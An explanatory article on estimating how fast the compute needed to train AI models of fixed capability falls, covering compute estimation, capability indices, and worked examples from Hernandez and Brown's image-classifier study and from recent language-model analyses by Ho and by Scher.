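# The "lines on a graph" method for estimating algorithmic progress in AI

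## What does it mean that AI models get cheaper to train, and how is the rate expressed?

The "lines on a graph" method estimates how much less computation it takes each year to train an AI model of the same ability. An analyst chooses a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with less computation than any model before them, plots each model's training computation against its release date, and fits a straight line. The line slopes downward, and its steepness is the rate.

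Most researchers call this fall in required computation "algorithmic progress". The label is a little misleading because better training data also lowers the requirement, so some researchers say "software progress" instead. "Cheaper" here means that training takes fewer arithmetic operations. The measure excludes the price of chips and electricity, as well as the cost of running the model after training.

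The practice is older than its name, which comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Ho used it in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay of 25 February 2026 in the group's Gradient Updates newsletter. Ho adds that the "level" is in practice a narrow range of scores, because an analyst who required one exact score would find no models. The essay contrasts the method with "fancy statistics", the statistical-model approach, in which researchers assume an equation linking capability, compute and time, fit it to all the AI models at once and derive the rate from the fitted numbers.

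### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Developers often don't disclose the total, so outsiders estimate it, mostly by one of two methods that Epoch AI describes in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*.

One route is to count the operations. A language model learns by reading text in small pieces called tokens and guessing each next one. When it makes a guess (the forward pass), every parameter, meaning every adjustable number in the network, takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That comes to about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters so that the error shrinks. It needs two calculations at each layer, one for the layer's own parameters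 and one for the error that passes down to the layer below, and each costs about as much as the forward pass did. So the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, and the total is 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training on the data more than once multiplies the result by the number of passes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token, only that part counts.

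Take Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives its size as 72 billion parameters and its training text as 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This number is usually written as 7.8e24. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 8.6e24 for the same model because it adds 10% for post-training, the later stages in which developers tune the model on worked examples and feedback. Epoch AI's database typically leaves those stages out. Developers trained the previous Qwen generation on only 7 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.0e24 FLOP for a model with 72 billion parameters. Part of the improvement from one generation to the next therefore came from using more computation. An estimate of algorithmic progress has to exclude that part, which the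 method does by holding the level of ability fixed.

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of a chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation is typically 30–50% for large runs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI built in 2020 with about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At 125 trillion operations a second, 86,400 seconds a day and 30% utilisation, the result is 8.1e21 FLOP. Both the utilisation and the number format, which determines the peak speed, are assumptions. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the published details allow it.

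Epoch AI grades each estimate of training compute in its database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, respectively. Its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is speculative because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Even a factor of 3 is large, since some well-known estimates put a whole year of algorithmic progress at about that much. For some models whose developers disclose little, Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores, and it warns against using those figures to study how scores relate to compute, because the argument would be circular.

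The compute total normally covers only the final training run. It excludes failed experiments and the compute of any larger model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one (distillation).

### Measuring capability

The method also needs a way to tell when two models are equally capable. Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers say it has saturated. Most recent benchmarks have saturated after a year or two, which is a short period for fitting a trend. Benchmarks also can't separate models that are too weak for them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and its much more capable successor, GPT-2, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics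 problems.

One answer is a combined index, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks from a company that tests AI models independently. Scher chose it partly because it is easy to understand. But an average of benchmarks saturates when its parts do, and the company then has to replace them. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, the leading models went from 73 on the old scale to 50 or below on version 4.0, although they had not become any worse. The latest version listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 5.0.1 of November 2026, has nine components. None of the ten benchmarks behind Scher's December 2025 scores is still among them in its old form. A score of 45 therefore means little without the version number, and the scores for all models on a line have to come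 from the same version.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, takes a different approach, borrowed from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It covers 41 benchmarks, and no model needs to have taken all of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

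Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 but different values of α, so a model with a capability of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together from the table of results, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are neither very high nor very low.

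The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed GPT-6 Astra highest, at 166. The index is most useful here because its formula uses neither training compute nor release date, so a trend linking capability to either of them cannot be an artefact of the formula. However, faults in the component benchmarks carry over to the index. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers can train towards particular benchmarks, in which case the index will overrate their models.

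### The capability–compute curve

With a capability score C and a training compute F for each model, Ho and colleagues write the relation between them as

C = k log F + b

where the logarithm is the natural one. The number k is the return on computation, that is, how much capability a model gains when the same recipe gets a bigger budget. The number b stands for the quality of the recipe, meaning the algorithms and data together. On a graph with log F along the bottom and C up the side, this is a rising straight line. A better recipe raises b and lifts the line, which is the same as shifting it to the left: the old level of capability now lies above a smaller amount of compute. Solving for F gives the size of the saving. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed for any given C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

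Ho and colleagues found an average k of 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. At that k, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points on their scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A new recipe that raises b by 0.39 gives the same gain with no extra compute, or reaches the old score with a tenth of the compute.

This equivalence is the idea behind effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a developer uses 7.8e24 FLOP with a recipe ten times as efficient as last year's, the effective compute is 7.8e25 FLOP, because last year's recipe would have needed that much to do equally well. This assumes that k stays fixed while b rises, so that the old and new lines are parallel and the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues say they make this assumption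 because they lack the data to test it. If new recipes also change k, the efficiency gain varies with scale, so there is no single number to multiply by.

Distillation also complicates the picture. Ho notes that it reduces the training compute needed to reach levels that a larger model has already reached, but does not let a developer whose largest run used 1e25 FLOP reach a higher level with the same compute. Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress, which the lines on the graph measure, is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Frontier progress is how much improvements in algorithms and data raise the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. Its rate may be different, since developers who are catching up can learn from the models ahead of them.

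### Slopes, factors and halving times

Analysts fit the line to the logarithm of compute, because a requirement that shrinks by the same proportion every year traces a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The slope therefore comes out in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, one order of magnitude being a factor of ten. Strictly it is negative, but the custom is to quote it without the minus sign. For a slope of s:

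annual reduction factor = 10^s

halving time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / s ≈ 3.6 / s

The annual reduction factor is the compute needed to reach a capability today divided by the compute needed to reach it a year later. The halving time is how long the compute requirement takes to fall by half. The last column below applies each rate to the 7.8e24 FLOP used to train Qwen2.5-72B.

| Slope (OOMs per year) | Annual reduction factor | Halving time | Compute needed one year later |
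|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.7× | 15 months | 4.5e24 FLOP |
| 0.48 | 3× | 7.5 months | 2.6e24 FLOP |
| 1.0 | 10× | 3.6 months | 7.8e23 FLOP |
| 1.76 | 58× | 2 months | 1.4e23 FLOP |

The bottom row is the higher of Scher's two headline results, rounded to "60×" in the title. The other, 16× a year, corresponds to a halving time of 2.9 months. Rates that sound different can be nearly the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, a halving time of eight months and factors of 4× and 3× a year, and converts the two factors into halving times of six and seven and a half months.

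Two models illustrate the conversion. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. Scher estimates that the newer model took 7.8e23 FLOP to train, compared with 8.6e24 for the older one, and it scored higher. Training compute therefore fell by 1.04 OOMs in 0.625 years, which is 1.67 OOMs per year, or roughly 46× per year. However, the newer model costs more to run on the Artificial Analysis benchmarks because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Scher puts that cost at about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

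The choice of unit matters when an analyst combines the slopes of several lines, one for each capability level, into a single number. Scher's main analysis yields twelve slopes, which average 1.48 OOMs per year, or about 30× a year. Converting each slope to an annual factor before averaging gives more than 2,500× a year, nearly all of it from one line with a slope of 4.48 OOMs per year.

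## How is the line drawn? The first example, image classifiers from 2012 to 2019

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who worked at OpenAI, drew the first such line for neural networks. It measured how much training compute was needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 a newer design needed 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer hardware doubles in efficiency every two years, would have given a factor of 11. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work that few others had tried to measure algorithmic progress in machine learning.

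The approach was familiar in older parts of computer science, where researchers took a fixed problem and measured how much faster newer software solved it. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected such evidence for logic problems, chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. It found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Some of its comparisons are close to the "lines on a graph" method. For example, the best solving time for 189 logic problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, two years apart, fell by 35% on average. Software for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation problem common in industry, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same problems and modern hardware.

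For machine learning, Grace had mostly accuracy scores, which showed steeply diminishing gains in percentage points. These gains are hard to interpret because one more point of accuracy may matter far more for a translation program that is already 90% accurate than for one that is 30% accurate. The scores also don't show how much computation was used to achieve them. Grace suggested that researchers could run historical algorithms on modern hardware to separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress. Hernandez and Brown did something close to that for image classifiers.

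### From a fixed accuracy to six records

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, with about 1.28 million images in the training set that Hernandez and Brown used. Researchers usually report top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the right label is among the program's five best guesses. In the first two ImageNet competitions, in 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong by this measure. AlexNet got 16.4% wrong in 2012, according to AI Impacts (2020).

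Hernandez and Brown set the capability level at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which is what AlexNet scored when they trained it themselves. The original paper had reported 83.0%, so "AlexNet level" here means the level of the modern copy. They then trained later architectures (network designs) from scratch, mostly with example code for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and with the settings that its developers suggest. For each one they noted how many epochs, or passes through the training images, it needed to do at least as well as AlexNet. The compute follows from

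training compute = epochs × images per epoch × operations per image × 3

The 3 adds in the backward pass, as in the formula for language models. (The formula printed in the paper omits it, but the paper's figures include it.) For AlexNet and for EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient model in the comparison, the results are

AlexNet: 90 × (1.28 × 10⁶) × (0.77 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

EfficientNet-b0: 4 × (1.28 × 10⁶) × (0.39 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

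and the first divided by the second is 44. The absolute numbers are less certain than the ratio. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for instance. But a counting convention that doubled the figure for every model would leave the ratios as they are, and the slope depends only on the ratios.

The price of training can fall much faster than the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown mention a contest in which the cost of training a network to a higher ImageNet accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Better algorithms, cheaper cloud computing, faster chips and better use of those chips all contributed.

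The paper's appendix lists 16 models, but only six were efficiency records when they came out. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 needed more compute than AlexNet. The well-known ResNet-50 needed nearly twice as much as the older GoogLeNet, though its final accuracy was much higher, at about 93%. None of these three models affects the line. In the table below, the dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of records, and the rest of the data comes from Hernandez and Brown.

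| Model | Date | Epochs needed | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 17 September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 17 April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3 July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 30 June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25× |
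| EfficientNet-b0 | 28 May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44× |

The models reduced training computation in different ways. GoogLeNet uses more than twice as much computation per image as AlexNet, but matches its accuracy after 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet v1 needs 24 epochs, with less than a fifth of AlexNet's computation per image. Hernandez and Brown credit several inventions, including sparser connections, shortcuts that let signals skip layers, and batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range during training. They acknowledge that they ran few experiments to isolate the effect of each. All six models learned from the same images, so better data can't explain the gains. This makes the line easier to interpret than the later ones for language models.

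Which models count as records also depends partly on which sizes their developers happened to release. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to suit the modest target of 79.1%, the compute it needed fell by a factor of 2.1. By their figures, that would have put it slightly ahead of GoogLeNet.

### Fitting the line

The calculation in this part isn't in the paper. It applies ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line, to the six gains and dates above. Let t be the number of years since 1 June 2012 and y the base-10 logarithm of the gain:

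| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | MobileNet v1 | ShuffleNet v1 | ShuffleNet v2 | EfficientNet-b0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 2.29 | 4.88 | 5.09 | 6.08 | 6.99 |
| y | 0 | 0.63 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |

The average of t is 4.22 and the average of y is 1.01. Least squares chooses the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope is

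s = Σ(t − 4.22)(y − 1.01) / Σ(t − 4.22)² = 7.75 / 33.81 ≈ 0.229 OOMs per year

The line rises because y measures the reduction in compute; if y measured compute itself, the line would fall at the same rate. The compute needed falls by a factor of 10^0.229, or about 1.7, each year. It therefore halves every 3.61 / 0.229 = 15.8 months, which agrees with the published 16. Joining only the first and last points gives 15.4 months.

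The points lie close to the line. ShuffleNet v1 is the farthest from it, with a gain of 21× where the line predicts 16×. The scatter gives the slope a standard error of 0.016 OOMs per year. With six points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors to either side of the slope, from 0.185 to 0.274 OOMs per year. This is equivalent to a gain of 1.5× to 1.9× a year, or a halving time of 13 to 20 months.

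This interval is probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the points scatter independently, but each record lies below the last by definition, and the two ShuffleNets share much of their design. It also assumes that the six gains are exact, but each depends on choices about how to train the networks.

### How much the training choices mattered

Every ratio is measured against AlexNet, so a change in AlexNet's training compute changes them all. Hernandez and Brown trained it for 90 epochs, following the original paper, but it reached 78.8%, almost its final score, by epoch 62. If its inventors had stopped there, the overall gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown mention this problem in a footnote, and saw no way to remove it without making the measurement much more complicated.

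The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network's parameters, had a larger effect. Developers lower it during training, and they usually cut it by a factor of ten every 30 epochs. Accuracy jumps after such a cut. In the first attempts, many networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, just after the cut, so the measurement depended on the schedule as much as on the network's design. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing the final accuracy.

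EfficientNet's developers supplied the figure for the last record by correspondence. It came from a run with one epoch of "warm-up", the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, instead of their usual five. In that run, the network needed four epochs in total. A fifth epoch would have reduced the gain from 44× to about 36×.

The next table shows the least-squares fit repeated with one change at a time. The second row uses the date of the competition that AlexNet won, which is also a defensible choice. The last two rows exaggerate the effect of the learning rate, because smoothing didn't help every network by that much.

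| Change | Slope (OOMs per year) | Annual reduction factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 1.7× | 15.8 months |
| AlexNet dated October 2012 | 0.24 | 1.7× | 15.1 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 needs a fifth epoch | 0.22 | 1.7× | 16.3 months |
| AlexNet stops at epoch 62 | 0.21 | 1.6× | 17.3 months |
| Every later model needs twice the compute | 0.19 | 1.6× | 18.8 months |
| Every later model needs four times the compute | 0.15 | 1.4× | 23.4 months |

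Even a fourfold error in five of the six points changes the annual factor only from 1.7× to 1.4×. The slope is this stable because the data span seven years, which spreads out any error in the gains. Hernandez and Brown also did a quick check at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50 and found a similar halving time of 17 months.

Retraining old networks with new tools can make them look more efficient than they were. Erdil and Besiroglu left re-implementations out of their dataset because they found the reported performance unreliable, and because re-implementations may benefit from later improvements in software libraries. Hernandez and Brown believed that their AlexNet had started from better initial parameter values than the original, which would have led them to underestimate the progress since 2012. Their comparison also put the later networks at a disadvantage, because the designers of those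 networks had tuned them for the best final accuracy and not for reaching 79.1% quickly. But retraining let Hernandez and Brown see the exact epoch at which each network passed the target, while a published paper usually gives only the final score and the length of the full run.

OpenAI invited other researchers to submit new records to its list. As of January 2025, nobody had changed the list since June 2020, and the AlexNet-level section still had the same six entries.

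### Comparisons between two models

Hernandez and Brown also looked for efficiency gains outside image recognition. There they had only pairs of models, an original and a more efficient successor. In translation, Google's Seq2Seq of 2014 took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its full run and matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through:

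(4.0 × 10¹⁹) / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

They worked out the gain in Go the same way. AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute than that of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero's performance after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so the gain was about 8×. The table lists all four pairs. The last column is an extra calculation that converts each gain to a yearly rate.

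| Task | Original → successor | Gain | Period | Implied annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq → Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 3.9× |
| English–French translation | GNMT → Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 9× |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero → AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 8× |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five → Rerun | 5× | 2 months | about 16,000× |

The Dota figure makes no sense as an annual rate, and Hernandez and Brown didn't present it as one. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota, and "Rerun" was the same team's second attempt, trained from scratch. Part of the saving had nothing to do with algorithms. The game's developers changed its rules about every two weeks during the ten months of the original training, so OpenAI Five had to keep adapting, while Rerun trained only on the final version. The period is also uncertain, since it is two months in the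 paper but three in OpenAI's announcement of the research. That difference alone lowers the implied annual factor from about 16,000× to 625×.

Dates also matter in the translation pairs. OpenAI's list dates GNMT, an earlier Google translation system, to January 2016 and the Transformer to January 2017, but the papers it links to came out in September 2016 and June 2017. Using the papers' dates shortens the gap from twelve months to nine and raises the implied factor from 9× to about 19× a year. Moving AlexNet's date by four months hardly changed the image classification line.

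Hernandez and Brown warned that the Go and Dota results cover short periods and are mostly the work of one research group, which puts them in "a different regime" from the results in image recognition and translation. They also listed the small number of data points, on only a few tasks, as a major limitation. All of the tasks had attracted heavy investment, and researchers already agreed that progress on them had been great. Grace had warned about this kind of selection in 2013, saying that people looking back tend to single out the problems that improved fastest, so those rates are likely to overstate progress in algorithms generally. Hernandez and Brown thought similar rates likely on similar tasks, but left open whether they would hold for others, such as some kinds of reasoning.

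### Why the method may understate progress

A line of this kind can't begin until some model has reached the capability level. This one starts with AlexNet in 2012 and shows how much less compute later models needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. But AlexNet was itself a large advance. Researchers could have tried to reach 79.1% by enlarging the systems of 2011, perhaps with an enormous amount of compute. The difference between that amount and what AlexNet used is also algorithmic progress, but it doesn't appear on the graph because nobody ran the experiment.

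One of Grace's logic problems shows such a leap clearly. The 1994 solver had not finished it by the 3,000-second limit, and the 1996 solver took 0.01 seconds. That is a gain of at least 300,000× in two years, though an expert had picked the examples to illustrate fast progress and the hardware is unclear. An analyst who started the line at the first successful solution would have missed the whole gain. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of optimisation problems that captures part of such a leap, because it adds 30,000 seconds to the total for any problem still unsolved after that time. ImageNet has no equivalent, because a classifier that never reaches 79.1% has no compute figure to enter.

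Hernandez and Brown thought that the missing gain was probably larger than the gain they had measured. They suggested, for example, that DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games, could easily have needed 1,000 or more times AlphaGo's compute to play Go equally well. This is only a plausible guess. The size of the missing gain also depends on which older system one imagines scaling up. For brute-force search, the factor is astronomical and, as they concede, may not mean much.

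The omission affected their most speculative estimate, that of growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Efficiency at AlexNet's level of performance had improved 25× by 2018, and multiplying the two gives an estimated 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They thought 25× was more likely too low than too high for the most advanced systems, because new capabilities might account for another factor of 100 or more.

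The measurement also omits some compute that would make the gain look smaller. EfficientNet came out of an automated search through many candidate designs, but its total of 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, like most compute totals, covers only the final training run. Other inventions made networks easier to train and so reduced the number of failed attempts, and the figures leave out that saving too. Hernandez and Brown didn't try to estimate the net effect of these omissions. For the larger problem of capabilities that no earlier system had reached, they proposed measuring how an old design improves with more compute, fitting a curve, and extrapolating to estimate the compute needed for a training run too expensive to carry out.

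## What has the method found for language models?

Hernandez and Brown could retrain every image classifier on their line because each run used little compute. Qwen2.5-72B took about 30 million times as much compute as AlexNet, and nobody retrains models of that size to estimate algorithmic progress. For language models, analysts instead collect each released model's benchmark scores, estimated training compute, and release date.

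The switch makes the estimates somewhat less precise. Without retraining, an analyst can't see when during training a model passed the chosen level, so has to accept models that finished somewhere near or above it and count the compute of the whole run. Errors in compute also matter more, because they differ from model to model and don't cancel out. And since developers choose their own training text, the line now includes gains from better data.

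### Two ways of choosing the models

Two analyses from late 2025 applied the method to recent language models. Ho and colleagues put theirs in an appendix, as a check on the statistical estimate in their main text. Scher made the lines the main analysis, on the grounds that an intuitive method is preferable to complicated modelling where one is available. The procedures are close relatives:

| | Ho and colleagues | Scher |
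|---|---|---|
| Measure of capability | Their own scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as of December 2025 |
| Capability level | A bucket 0.3 units wide | A threshold, one every 5 points from 5 to 65 |
| Start of the line | The first model in the bucket with a compute estimate | The first model at or above the threshold with a compute estimate |
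| Later points | Models in the bucket that used less compute than any before them | Models at or above the threshold that used less compute than any before them |
| Fewest records for a line | Three | Two |

Scher took the compute figures from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few that looked wrong, and kept only those that Epoch AI grades "confident" or "likely".

The upper end of a bucket matters when a new model is both cheaper and much better than the old ones. Scher counts such a model at every threshold it clears. Ho and colleagues count it only in buckets that contain its score, so the line for a lower bucket can miss a real saving. The advantage of buckets is that the models on each line are similar in capability, whereas a threshold line can end with a model far more capable than its first.

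### The ten buckets

Ho and colleagues moved the bucket up the scale and fitted a line wherever they had enough records. The last column adds slopes calculated from their rounded rates.

| Bucket | Number of models | Annual reduction factor | Slope (OOMs per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.1 | 12 | 5× | 0.70 |
| 0.9–1.2 | 11 | 3× | 0.48 |
| 1.2–1.5 | 9 | 400× | 2.60 |
| 1.3–1.6 | 7 | 300× | 2.48 |
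| 1.4–1.7 | 12 | 10× | 1.00 |
| 1.7–2.0 | 10 | 40× | 1.60 |
| 1.8–2.1 | 8 | 20× | 1.30 |
| 1.9–2.2 | 9 | 10× | 1.00 |
| 2.0–2.3 | 8 | 2× | 0.30 |
| 2.1–2.4 | 6 | 2× | 0.30 |

The median estimate is 10× a year. Ho and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable" because so few models meet the conditions for comparison that one unusual model can produce a rate like 400×.

The table's ten rows also contain less information than ten independent estimates would, because neighbouring buckets share up to two thirds of their range. The two very high rates come from neighbouring buckets, so they may well reflect the same models. Steps of 0.1 would give fourteen buckets between 0.8 and 2.4, and the four missing ones presumably had fewer than three efficiency records.

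The same appendix also runs the method the other way round, by fixing the compute and measuring the rise in capability. It takes models whose training compute lies within a factor of √2 of some reference amount, picks out those that set a new high score, and fits a line through them. Nineteen reference amounts, from about 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, give gains of 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year, with a median of about 0.4. Ho and colleagues leave the result in those units. Their average return on computation, k = 0.168, allows a rough conversion:

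e^(0.4 / 0.168) ≈ 11× a year

That is close to the median of the buckets. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both results use the same dataset and would share any errors in it. The range is no narrower, since gains of 0.1 and 1.6 units convert to about 1.8× and 14,000× a year.

### The thirteen thresholds

Scher's dataset has 80 models that score at least 5 on the index, but only two that score at least 65. The weights in the last column are Scher's own and are used to calculate one of the two headline figures.

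| Threshold | Efficiency records | First record | Last record | Slope (OOMs per year) | Annual reduction factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 15 March 2023 | 14 August 2025 | 1.20 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 March 2023 | 23 April 2024 | 1.85 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 15 March 2023 | 15 July 2025 | 1.04 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 15 March 2023 | 15 July 2025 | 0.93 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 23 July 2024 | 15 July 2025 | 2.32 | 210× | 9 |
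| 30 | 5 | 24 December 2024 | 10 September 2025 | 1.22 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 20 January 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 1.41 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 20 January 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 1.22 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 17 February 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 4.48 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 August 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 0.32 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 5 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 1.05 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 5 August 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 0.75 | 5.7× | 0 |
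| 65 | 1 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | – | – | – |

Nine of the twelve lines fall by at least a factor of 10 a year. The other three fall more slowly, but one of them falls by a factor of 2.1 a year, which is still faster than the AlexNet line's 1.7.

The lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 all start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, because the dataset has no earlier model with both a score and a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier, in November 2022, and scored 8.3, but it is missing because it has no compute estimate. The line for 5 therefore probably starts too high, which makes it too steep. Scher acknowledges the gap and gives the two lowest thresholds less weight.

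Most of the lines also cover short periods compared with the AlexNet line's seven years. Those for 30 and above each cover less than nine months, and the three with a weight of zero each cover less than two months. Only the lines for 5, 15 and 20 cover more than two years, and they give 16×, 11× and 8.6× a year. These three estimates are more reliable than the rest because an error in one model's compute affects a long line less than a short one, though the start of the line for 5 is doubtful.

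### Combining the lines into one rate

A reader usually wants one number, and there are several ways to get it. For the ten buckets of Ho and colleagues, the three most common averages are

arithmetic mean = (5 + 3 + 400 + 300 + 10 + 40 + 20 + 10 + 2 + 2) / 10 ≈ 79× a year

geometric mean = 10^(mean slope) = 10^1.18 ≈ 15× a year

median = 10× a year

The arithmetic mean is high because two buckets contribute 700 of the 792 total. The geometric mean suits lines fitted to the logarithm of compute, and it reduces the effect of extreme values but doesn't remove it. The median depends only on the middle of the list, so it would still be 10× if the highest rate were 400,000×.

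One could also average the share of the original compute that developers still need after a year. For a rate of 5× this is 20%, and for 400× it is 0.25%. The ten shares average 18%, which is equivalent to 5.5× a year. Slow lines dominate this average just as fast lines dominate the arithmetic mean. Scher's twelve slopes spread out in the same order:

| Way of combining | Ho and colleagues, ten buckets | Scher, twelve thresholds |
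|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the annual factors | 79× | 2,500× |
| Mean of the slopes (geometric mean) | 15× | 30× |
| Median | 10× | 16× |
| Mean share of compute still needed | 5.5× | 10× |

Scher's two headline figures are the median, 16× a year, and a weighted mean of the slopes, which isn't in this table. The weights reflect a subjective judgement of how far to trust each line, and thresholds with more efficiency records tend to get more. Multiplying each slope by its weight, adding up and dividing by the total weight of 68 gives

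119.4 / 68 ≈ 1.76 OOMs per year

or 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×. The line for 45 has 12% of the weight but supplies 30% of the sum. The median is less exposed to that line. It does include the three short lines to which Scher gave no weight, but dropping them would only raise it from 16× to 17×. The median is the better summary of this table, since the difference between 16× and 57× comes largely from one or two steep lines.

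Scher's personal estimate, which takes other studies into account, is that catch-up progress is about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Scher had previously assumed 3×. In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess for software progress is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho's guess is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, which the lines mostly leave out.

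The headline estimates have been cited more widely than the intervals around them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the range of estimates as 3× to 60× a year. It discusses rules that apply only to training runs above some threshold of compute. To keep covering equally capable models, a government would have to halve the threshold every seven and a half months at 3× a year, or every two months at 60×.

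### A check on two models

Scher also tested the higher headline figure on Qwen2.5-72B and its successor Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took 11 times less compute to train. At 57× a year, a saving of that size should take

12 × log₁₀(8.6 × 10²⁴ / 7.8 × 10²³) / log₁₀(57) ≈ 7.1 months

and the actual gap between the releases was about 7.5 months. The same formula gives 10.4 months at 16× a year and 26 months at 3×. So the pair fits the higher headline well, and it fits 3× badly.

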